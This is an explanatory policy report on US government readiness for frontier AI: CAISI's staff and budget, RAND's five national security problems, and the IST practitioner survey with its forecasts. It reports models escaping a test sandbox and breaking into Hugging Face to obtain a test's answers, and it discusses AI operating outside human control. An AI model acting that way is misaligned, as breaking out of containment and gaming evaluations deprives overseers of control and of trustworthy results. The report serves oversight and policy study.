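# Is government prepared for advanced AI? Expertise and readiness in the national security community

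## What would a prepared government be able to do?

A government is prepared for advanced AI if it can see a change in AI capability coming, decide what to do and act in time. The question arises mainly in national security, because software that can find flaws in computer networks or explain laboratory work with viruses has military and intelligence uses as well as commercial ones. The decisions would fall to the strategic community, which consists of the officials, military officers, intelligence analysts, defence planners, legislators' staff and think-tank scholars who shape national security policy. What they can achieve depends on state capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal authority, information and equipment a government needs to carry out its decisions.

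### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), shows how quickly frontier models have improved. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about five minutes, while GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. Another OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of experts in 2025 on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, although most virologists in a survey had expected no model to surpass a top team until after 2030.

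The models of 2026 have gone further. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody directed the intrusion. The models broke in to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, as CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) recounts. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

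The US government learned about the cryptography discoveries from the companies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that three days before the companies' announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other cybersecurity offices told the public that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries to them. The NSA is the government's own code-making and code-breaking agency.

Governments were in a stronger position with earlier strategic technologies. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet came out of US Department of Defense research. In AI, according to Egan and colleagues, private companies own almost 94 per cent of the computing power in the United States, and the company that trained a model knows the most about what it can do. They call the result "a public problem in private hands". Companies also depend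 on the government. A company without access to weapons secrets cannot judge alone how much a model's answer would help a bomb-maker, which is why Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024. But the company usually decides when to start talking to the government. In July 2026 CNAS noted that policymakers often learned of serious incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. The government also did not oversee the models that companies used internally, which early that year were about two months ahead of the public ones.

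### From the 2021 verdict to the present debate

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to judge national readiness. The bipartisan commission had 15 members, drawn from technology, national security, business and academia, and delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission's leaders, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and they named the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle to buying, building and fielding AI.

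Buying, building and fielding are all forms of adoption, but the commission's complaint was wider. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) summarised it, the government lacked the organisation and resources to win a technology competition, could not defend against AI-enabled threats, and could not adopt AI quickly. A government can learn to adopt AI quickly and still be unable to defend against those threats. Adopting AI means giving staff useful tools, while understanding it means knowing what a model can do, how it fails, and what a rival or a criminal could do with it. An army could give every officer a chatbot and still have nobody who can tell the president whether next month's model is dangerous. A testing office can also know a model thoroughly while colleagues in the next department cannot run it on their own networks.

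Adoption can even erode agencies' understanding if contractors do all the work. In its chapter *Technical Talent in Government*, NSCAI warned that agencies relying solely on contractors for digital expertise would no longer understand the technology well enough to buy it wisely.

The commission reported more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Policy then turned towards the models themselves. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of powerful models to report to the government. The next month the Commerce Department founded an AI Safety Institute for model evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute remained and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.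 Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Both offices carry out pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before its public release, and both have relied largely on companies' consent.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the argument over government's role started again. By early June the White House had issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for sharing models before release (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

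### Five problems, and the decisions they could force

Much of the planning debate concerns AI that does not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, but writers define it differently, and their forecasts depend on the definition they use. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.) RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that security leaders, whether or not they expect such AI soon, must be ready to adapt their plans to events that could happen this decade.

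The best-known list of what such events might involve comes from testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 by Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) defines AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. The five problems below are Mitre's, with decisions added here as illustrations.

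The first is a decisive new weapon. Mitre's example is a cyber capability so good at finding and exploiting flaws that one attack disables the victim's means of retaliating. A president who learned that a rival was months from such a capability would have to decide whether to disconnect important military networks for repair, accepting weaker forces in the meantime.

AGI might also shift national power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it at scale. Mitre draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that using a technology well matters more than inventing it first. OpenAI makes a related claim that general-purpose advances and long-run economic change have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The decisions in this case look like ordinary budgeting, such as whether a navy should still order submarines that will serve for decades if AI makes them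 easier to find.

The third item on the list is wider access to weapons that could kill on a large scale. A model might act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step to someone without training. Mitre adds that knowing how to build such a weapon is different from building it, so officials would have to decide whether to hold back a commercially valuable model because of a risk they could not measure precisely.

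The fourth problem is AI that acts outside human control and against its designers' intentions. In a bad case, the government might have to decide whether to order data centres to shut down machines running an AI agent, even though hospitals and banks also depended on them.

The last problem is instability, which could arise if states act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress. Suppose intelligence agencies reported with moderate confidence that China was close to AGI. The president would have to choose between sabotage, negotiation and waiting, and the reliability of the agencies' assessment would depend on whether their analysts understood the technology.

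NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports Mitre's warning that progress on one of these problems can worsen another. For instance, racing to get a decisive weapon first could alarm a rival into acting early.

### Three capacities and an invented case

Mitre's list describes what might happen, while Egan and colleagues set out three capacities a government would need in order to cope. Situational awareness is the ability to detect, analyse and understand new AI capabilities. Policy agility is the ability to change rules and other policies quickly when those capabilities require it. Incident response is the ability to contain an AI-related emergency and learn from it.

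Suppose a company finishes training a model, and the company's biologists find that it can help a careful amateur overcome the laboratory failures that usually stop people from growing a dangerous virus. The company plans to release the model in three weeks.

Somebody in government first has to learn of the problem. The company might tell CAISI, or CAISI might find the problem in pre-deployment testing. But the company might keep quiet. Egan and colleagues mention a developer whose lawyers reportedly advised against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for fear of liability and regulation. Publishing worrying results can also put a company at a commercial disadvantage by making its model look worse than a rival's model with the same fault. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider a nearly identical case and warn that executives might hesitate to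 approach the administration at all if disclosure isn't required.

An official then has to judge the finding, and this is the first step where a lack of expertise would stop the process. A high score on virology questions does not establish that the model would help an amateur do something they couldn't do with a search engine. To settle that, the official needs a virologist with a security clearance and an evaluator who can measure the full extent of the model's abilities and how easily a user could get around its refusals. Without them, the official has only the company's summary and cannot tell whether the alarm is real.

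The experts would also have to estimate how long the country has. Egan and colleagues observe that once a frontier model has a capability, foreign, cheaper or open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) reliably acquire it soon after. The experts' estimate must then reach the health and police agencies that will use it. An independent commission concluded that the US government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001, but that this intelligence was scattered among agencies that did not share it.

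Suppose the experts conclude that the help is real and that an equivalent model will be available to download in eight months. The government would then need policy agility. Officials could ask the company to restrict the model to vetted laboratories, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and start buying protective equipment. An ordinary federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to final form, but there are faster routes. Agencies can skip the usual public comment period for "good cause", and in March 2020 Congress took just over a week to negotiate and pass the CARES Act, its pandemic relief law.

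Acting quickly does not help an official who cannot say what the rule should cover. An official who doesn't understand the models well may write an order that cuts off vaccine researchers, or one that a developer can evade by slightly retraining the model. A broad rule becomes more tempting when nobody can write a narrow one, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that future jumps in capability could leave policymakers with no choice but a crackdown. They also point out that delay is more dangerous in biology than in software. Mythos gave defenders a tool for patching their own code, so a few weeks' lead might have been enough, but developing vaccines and building stockpiles takes much longer.

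Finally, suppose the precautions came too late and a hospital reports a cluster of unusual infections. Doctors and public health agencies know how to treat patients and trace contacts. The new difficulty is recognising AI's role. Egan and colleagues note that investigators may be unable to tell whether a biological or cyber incident is AI-driven. They would have to know which companies' records to request and how to read them. The authorities should expect further attempts if the culprit used a model that thousands of others have downloaded, but if the culprit stole a restricted model, they need to find the copy.

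How officials respond to a cyberattack depends on who or what they think caused it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe crisis exercises they ran at RAND, in which participants played senior national security officials facing a massive cyberattack. The players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

A good response ends with an investigation whose lessons improve the other two capacities. The United States had a body for this in cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025.

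### How to tell whether a government is prepared

Outsiders cannot test a real government with the invented case, so they have to infer its preparedness from inputs such as staff and money, plans such as strategies and committees, and performance in real events.

Inputs such as funding and staff are the easiest to count and compare, but the counts can be wrong. When Egan and colleagues tried to find CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2024, appropriations documents indicated $10 million, but the true figure may have been nearer $6 million. Staff numbers can mislead because an "AI specialist" may be an expert in evaluating models or in buying software, and only an expert in evaluating models could have judged the virus finding. A small team with good access to the companies may also achieve more than a large one without it.

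Plans show what officials have thought about and sometimes who would be in charge, but they go out of date. The government first published the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2016 and did not substantively revise it for eight years, while the threats changed. Committees can also give a misleading picture of readiness if they work on a related but different problem. The federal council of chief AI officers coordinates agencies' adoption of AI, and Egan and colleagues argue that this does not sufficiently prepare the government for national security risks, which require different expertise.

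Performance in real events deserves the most weight because it tests people, plans and authority together, but there have been few such events and outsiders see only some of them. Available evidence suggests OpenAI did not know of the Hugging Face intrusion until about a week afterwards, and CNAS relays the view that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". Luck also affects outcomes. The models in the Hugging Face intrusion reached limited internal datasets and credentials, and a government that did little would have come through unharmed.

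Some events are also hard to grade as simply a success or a failure. In the cryptography case, agencies issued a warning and advice before any known attack, as a prepared government should. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and companies coordinated their message. And the government was able to act early because two companies had looked for the weaknesses and reported what they found.

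## What do national security practitioners expect, and do they feel ready?

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners who would have to judge a dangerous model. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that most expected human-level AI by the early 2030s, and most named slow response as a major gap in the country's defences against AI threats.

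### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It recruited people through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the respondents are a convenience sample (people the researchers could reach) rather than a cross-section of the profession. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered participants $150 to complete it. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

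All the respondents were based in the United States, and about 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff. Among those with government experience, 47 per cent had served in the Defense Department and 36 per cent in the State Department. Only 17 per cent, or about 16 people, had worked in or for Congress, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of legislators' staff.

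Ninety-three per cent of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. Officials who have never thought about frontier models would be a bigger worry in a crisis, but they probably weren't invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Such people may expect AGI sooner than other practitioners do and judge the government's efforts more harshly.

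The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, supported the survey and partnered with IST on it. In October 2025 it had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but a partner with a strong position can still influence which subjects a survey covers, and several questions concerned catastrophe and loss of control. IST also showed every respondent the answer options in the same order, which can favour options near the top.

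The survey's timing also matters. It opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, as Tkeshelashvili pointed out at the launch event (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Expectations elsewhere have kept changing, and by November the defence press was carrying predictions that superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

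### Forecasts of AGI and of losing control

IST asked about "AGI-like" systems, which it defined as future AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the years by which they thought such AI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The median 50 per cent year, treated as the best guess, was 2032, and 80 per cent of respondents chose 2035 or earlier. If the median is right, AGI will arrive during the term of the president elected in 2028.

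IST defined superintelligence as AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains. The median forecast for its arrival was 2038, and the median respondent expected it about five years after AGI. (The median dates for AGI and superintelligence are six years apart, but the median of individual gaps can differ from the gap between medians.) Twenty people said the transition would never happen. If the 2038 figure leaves them out, it describes only those who expect superintelligence.

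Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical. Only 5 per cent were very confident. Planners therefore cannot infer from these responses that they will have time to prepare once the signs appear.

They disagreed even more about control. IST asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and they clustered towards the two ends. Respondents may have had different events in mind. Someone thinking of an AI agent that escapes a test environment for a few days could reasonably answer 90 per cent, while someone thinking of a system that nobody can ever shut down might say 5. In written answers, some respondents also described a slower loss of control, in which officials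 hand over one task after another until nobody remembers how to do the work without AI.

At least half of those who answered put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent or less, so the median does not support Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*, was closer to the data. It used the finding that 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or higher.

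### Fears and limits

This group worried more about adversaries misusing AI than about humans losing control of it. When respondents ranked their top three AI threats to US national security, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51 per cent included automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI was included by 39 per cent, the same share as security flaws in AI systems. In military use, the highest-ranked concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. Fifty-four per cent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 per cent thought it would lower it.

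Respondents agreed most strongly about nuclear weapons. Ninety-six per cent said humans must make any decision to use them, and 89 per cent opposed letting AI autonomously control nuclear command systems. Smaller majorities supported banning lethal autonomous action without human authorisation (56 per cent) and the use of AI in mass surveillance (52 per cent). On the general trade-off between speed and safety, 38 per cent wanted a balance, while 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed.

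Some of the most striking figures come from optional sections that only a few specialists answered. Of the 42 respondents to the cybersecurity section, 57 per cent expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 81 per cent thought it would very likely improve every kind of cyber defence on IST's list. Nobody was highly confident that operators could control an AI system once it had gone beyond its assigned task in cyberspace. Twenty-eight per cent were somewhat confident, 48 per cent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent had no confidence or thought it might be impossible. In their opening discussion, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the 48 and 26 per cent figures without mentioning that they come from 42 people.

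The chemical and biological section had 25 respondents, so one answer could move a result by four percentage points. A third said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37 per cent expected it to do so within two to three years. At the launch, a biosecurity adviser from Johns Hopkins University added these figures and said 70 per cent believed AI was already raising the risk.

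### What the 61 per cent figure means

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, led with the finding that a majority of national security experts saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above the level they would tolerate. The majority was 61 per cent.

IST calculated this figure from two survey questions. The first asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26 per cent chose a probability of at least 10 per cent, and most chose a lower one. The second asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. The limit was below 1 per cent for 35 per cent of respondents, while 12 per cent would accept a risk of 20 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name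 a limit.

Only 56 of the 111 people who took the survey gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these 56, 45 per cent (about 25 people) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 per cent (about nine) put it in the same range, and 39 per cent (about 22) put it in a lower one. The first two groups make up the 61 per cent, or about 34 people, who are 31 per cent of everyone who took the survey.

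If none of the other 55 thought the risk had reached their limit, the share for the whole sample would be 31 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 80 per cent. People who decline to put a number on catastrophe may also differ from those who will. The data therefore do not show that a majority of this sample held that view, let alone a majority of national security experts.

The nine people in the middle group are also hard to classify, because respondents chose ranges rather than exact numbers. One range ran from 1 per cent to just under 5, so IST would count someone who thought the risk was 1.5 per cent and would accept up to 4 per cent as "at" their limit, even though they were below it.

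Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. In their numbered finding, they correctly report that a majority of the 56 practitioners placed the risk "at or above" their threshold. But in a summary box and a chart heading, they say that most placed it above, when only 45 per cent did. The foreword also wrongly attributes the result to conversations with more than 100 experts. Even so, about 25 experienced practitioners believe their country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should accept.

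### Where they see the gaps in readiness

IST asked respondents to choose the most significant gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, allowing more than one answer. The most common choice was speed of response (59 per cent), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48 per cent) and coordination between government and companies (38 per cent). All three concern how institutions work, and better AI tools alone would not give an agency the legal authority to act or a contact at the right company.

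The written answers give more detail but are harder to count. They were optional, and IST used large language models to find themes before its researchers read the full responses. IST mostly uses words such as "many" and "several" to describe how common a view was.

Respondents complained most often that their colleagues underestimate how quickly AI improves. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said the establishment assumes it has time to react, and that colleagues are only now starting conversations specialists had years ago. A summary box describes "near-universal agreement" that the sector underestimates the pace, but the numbered findings, again the better guide, do not go that far. According to one finding, respondents saw errors in both directions. For instance, leaders might overestimate what current models can do while underestimating how hard it is to build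 them into military equipment. A government that makes both mistakes could buy a system that doesn't work and still be unprepared for a later one that does.

Many respondents traced such errors to a lack of technical knowledge, particularly among senior officials, which they said left the government dependent on vendors. One respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Several feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy in their favor, and Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, emphasized this fear of regulatory capture in its coverage.

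Independent testing would reduce the dependence, but respondents said the government does too little of it. They described long underinvestment, no independent evaluation process and no reliable way to benchmark frontier models. Yet they had more faith in testing than in any other safeguard on IST's list, with 74 per cent rating model testing and evaluation four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risk (a summary box gives 79 per cent).

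Respondents who raised loss of control also said that if an evaluator found evidence of a model escaping its operators' control, no threshold would oblige anyone to act on it and no process would turn it into a decision. One expected that signals would come but doubted that officials would be prepared for what followed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this a "shared recognition" in a summary box but attribute it to "a smaller but insistent group" in the numbered finding. Outsiders can check whether such thresholds and procedures exist. Their absence would matter whichever side is right about warning signs, because an official with no authority to respond can do little with even a clear warning.

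The most direct question about preparedness was in the optional nuclear section, which 42 people answered. IST asked how prepared the government was to manage AI in nuclear systems, and according to a chart heading, almost nobody thought it was prepared. The respondents were well placed to judge, since most specialised in defence or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the result covers one narrow and unusually secretive field, so it is weak evidence of whether the government could handle a new commercial model.

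### Data, procurement and doubts about AGI

Some respondents thought other problems mattered more than a shortage of experts. IST asked what would help or hinder the US military in integrating AI. People's skills were again the most common theme, but many answers pointed to data. One respondent expected success to depend more on data architecture (how an organisation stores information and shares it between systems) than on talent, computing power or doctrine. Military data often sits in separate systems that cannot communicate, and classification rules make it harder to combine. Even operators who understand an AI model well can do little with it if it cannot access the data.

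About a quarter of the answers on obstacles cited slow and outdated procurement. Some respondents blamed the culture behind it, in which officials tolerate almost no failed programmes. Others thought the outcome would depend on whether leaders were willing to reorganise and let units experiment. One argued that the military that learned fastest would outperform its rivals even if its AI was slightly worse.

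These answers are consistent with the ones about missing expertise because IST asked a different question. Respondents were describing what holds back adoption when they named data and procurement, but they complained about vendors and testing when asked what the national security community fails to understand.

A minority rejected the terms AGI and superintelligence. One respondent did not consider them useful for policy, and another argued that the government can improve its capabilities without deciding whether AGI is likely. Several suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment. Respondents who doubted AGI were not always confident in the government. One thought the country was vastly overestimating the gains from current AI and vastly underestimating its risks. An official who holds that view would still want independent testing, if only to avoid paying for systems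 that fail.

### How their forecasts compare with other groups'

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters. They cite a model from the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. Judging by its name, the Metaculus question sets a lower bar than human-level intelligence in all domains.

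Another group of forecasters, surveyed at almost the same time, gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of a standing panel, conducted from 20 April to 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. Two of the four people who wrote IST's survey work at the Forecasting Research Institute.

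Under the panel's definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panellists estimated whether and when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

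These dates are conditional, which makes them look earlier than they are. Multiplying the 80 per cent by the later figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests the experts' estimate reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065. IST's practitioners put the 50 per cent date at 2032, about two decades earlier or more.

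Part of the difference must come from the definitions. The panel's AGI has to be on sale within a price limit and do well in every desk job, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it has arrived. IST's definition sounds just as demanding, since it covers "all domains", but it includes no test, so a respondent could name the year in which an impressive laboratory system might exist. The two groups would still differ if they shared a definition, because many of IST's respondents work on AI risk and the panel includes people chosen for their forecasting records.

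Relying on the later dates would be risky. The panel also forecast how long a software task the best model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters said 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. The panel's members have also raised their view of AI's likely importance since 2025, the superforecasters more than the experts.

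The companies' own staff expect rapid change too. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic with American adults. It found that 91 per cent of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, while only 5 per cent of US workers thought this about their own jobs. A Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the surveys took place in August 2026 and covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

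| Group | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| US national security practitioners (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Year AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Year most panellists agree that an affordable commercial system beats top professionals at non-physical work, if this happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
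| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Same as the AI experts | Median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff (Sacher and colleagues) | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91 per cent expect it |
| US adults (Sacher and colleagues) | Same as the Anthropic staff | 39 per cent expect it |

Nobody asked the practitioners the Nobel question, so their expectations cannot be compared directly with those of the public or Anthropic's employees. AI might make a great discovery in chemistry years before it matches humans in every domain, so a practitioner who expects AGI in 2032 could answer the Nobel question either way. Anthropic's employees see new models before outsiders do, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress.

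If officials share this agreement about current abilities, a briefing on what today's models can do might barely change their expectations of the future. Personal experience of the tools may matter more. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 26 per cent of US adults reported that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues did not show that such experience raises people's expectations, and enthusiasts may simply use the tools better.

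### Do officials know what they think they know?

IST asked respondents which advanced AI concepts they were familiar with and how often they used AI tools, but it did not check their answers. Respondents who wrote that senior officials lacked technical expertise were giving an opinion, mostly about other people, and specialists in many fields think their superiors know too little about the subject.

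No published study appears to have tested what national security officials, military officers or legislators' staff know about frontier AI, though agencies may have tested their own staff and kept the results secret. Even research on these groups' opinions is thin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, the page that introduced the survey project, notes how little empirical work exists on how national security actors perceive AGI and prepare for it. The institute's announcement of the launch event, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), describes the survey as the first unclassified one of its kind.

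IST's survey also happened to test a different skill, reasoning with probabilities. Seventeen of the 111 respondents gave timeline forecasts that could not all be true, for example by naming an earlier year for a 90 per cent chance of AGI than for a 50 per cent chance. Another two listed their years in exactly reverse order. These errors may reflect a confusing form more than ignorance of AI. But officials will have to reason with probabilities when they receive intelligence about a rival's progress, and about one in six of this experienced group made mistakes in doing so.

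Evidence about public servants in general also comes from self-reports. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, reports in *How ARC can help your work in government* that 60 per cent of respondents to its global surveys use generative AI at work, 35 per cent have received any guidance on it and 15 per cent have had specific training. More than 1,500 public servants from over 50 countries have used the network's AI Readiness Check, according to Thian's *Apolitical develops AI self-assessment tool for public officers in diverse roles*. The check is a self-assessment, so an overconfident official could appear ready when they are not.

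Proper tests are possible. Researchers have written multiple-choice examinations of AI knowledge, and *Development of an AI literacy assessment for non-technical individuals* describes one designed for people without a technical background, in a study of what teachers know. An examination for the strategic community would need harder and more specific questions. It could show officials a company's summary of a virology evaluation and ask what further evidence they would need before restricting the model, or ask whether a developer can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. (It can't.)

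## How much frontier AI expertise does the US government have?

The US government does not appear to publish a count of its frontier AI experts. The best-documented group is the small staff of CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing frontier models. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from a think tank close to the Trump administration, puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees and calls the office the government's "densest concentration of AI talent".

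Most of these employees are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists who came from AI companies, universities or start-ups. The head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its designers intended. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that many people consider the team among the strongest technical groups in Washington. There are doubts about whether so few people can cover the work, and whether anyone has to listen to them.

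### CAISI's tasks and its access to models

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specialises in measurement. Since it was renamed in June 2025, it has been the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST 2025). In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI. Most documents about the office still call it CAISI.

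The America First Policy Institute lists 15 recommendations for CAISI in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. CAISI should evaluate frontier models for national security risks, especially chemical and biological ones, and examine Chinese models for political bias. It should also help write standards for high-security data centres, help agencies gather intelligence on foreign AI projects, revise the government's playbooks for cyber incidents and organise a hackathon. CAISI has at most two employees for each recommendation, and the work calls for different kinds of expert, since someone who can test a model's answers about toxins is rarely the right person to write a security standard for a data centre.

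The plan is also not binding. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that it uses "should" rather than "shall" in its directions to agencies.

CAISI gets access to unreleased models only if companies agree. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a NIST notice, announced pre-deployment testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two sides had renegotiated these from earlier partnerships to fit the administration's priorities. CAISI also has agreements with other developers, including OpenAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements from its website without explanation, but two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing was continuing.

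No statute establishes CAISI or gives it powers. It cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. It seems to have tested Mythos, but it had only a peripheral part in the government's decisions about the model.

CAISI can do more than its staff numbers suggest when it works with a company. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published the first benchmark (a standardised test) from a research agreement it and CAISI had announced 20 months earlier. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the benchmark, DualChem, as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models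 usually answered even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its experience in building tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said governments need their own tests because models learn the widely available ones, which makes their scores misleading. He added that Scale could "easily" build more in any field the government cares about. That would suit CAISI, which has 30 employees, but NSCAI's warning about contractors applies here too, since CAISI needs enough experts of its own to tell good tests from bad ones.

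### Fifteen million dollars and an unfinished bill

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Congress appropriated up to $10 million of this. The rest was half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the Institute for Progress and Transformer both split it evenly between them.

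The congressional statement that accompanied the appropriation, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, with up to $10 million of that for CAISI. The $10 million is a ceiling, so CAISI could have received less. CAISI is the government's main office for frontier models, and it gets less than a fifth of the AI money of NIST, its parent agency.

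The budget largely explains the size of the staff. In the Institute for Progress's cost model, a technical employee on the top ordinary federal salary costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for the computing power CAISI needs to run its tests.

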